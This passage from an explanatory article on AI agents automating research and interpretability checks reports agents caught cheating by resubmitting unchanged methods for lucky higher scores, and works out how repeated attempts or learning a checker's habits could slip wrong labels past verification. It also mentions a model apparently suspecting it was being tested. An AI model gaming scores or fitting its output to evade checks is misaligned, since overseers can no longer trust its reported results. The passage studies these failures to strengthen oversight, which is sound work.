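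They also used the held-back benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they could no longer use it to test that choice without bias. They instead tested the chosen methods on simulated conversations that had played no part in the selection, and the methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem.

A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

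Selection worked in this study because the score was close to what people wanted. If a model stops lying on new tests, the training method has worked to that extent, even if nobody knows why. Some interpretability claims can be scored in a similar way, such as the claim that a circuit reproduces the network's output on new sentences. But no benchmark contains the true account of what an activation in a trained language model represents, so a high score for an explanation may reflect something other than its accuracy. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

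### Checks the producer hasn't seen

A new check can undo much of the effect of selection if it played no part in choosing the labels. Suppose somebody applies one to the 962 labels that passed after up to 50 attempts. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 396 labels would pass, and 93% of those would be right. The search would already have used about 11,500 checks, so 962 more would increase the total by about 8%.

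The protection holds only if the producer doesn't learn the result and try again. Together, the two checks pass 0.25% of wrong labels, so 50 attempts at a hard feature would get a wrong label through about 12% of the time. About 1,000 attempts, which an AI system can easily make, would bring the probability back to 92%.

Fresh counterexamples help for a similar reason. If the checker writes near misses after the producer has committed to a label, the producer can't have fitted the label to them. Over many rounds of training, though, the producer could learn what kinds of near misses the checker tends to write.

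The new check also has to catch mistakes that the original one misses. A separately trained reconstructing model can expose a private code, but it may be just as insensitive to invented details. A probe checks differently, by reading the activation directly. Dingeto trained a small language model so that probes could read certain content from its activations. A new probe then scored a true claim about that content above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without that training. It did almost as well on false claims edited to get a high reconstruction score. But the method works only for content chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model.

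Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their explanations mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, even before anything in the conversation suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

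Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answer against which to check explanations suggesting that the model silently suspected it was being tested. They rewrote the tests to be more realistic, and such explanations became less common or stayed equally rare. This supports using the explanations to compare the model's suspicion between tests, but the researchers don't claim that the explanations show how strong that suspicion is.
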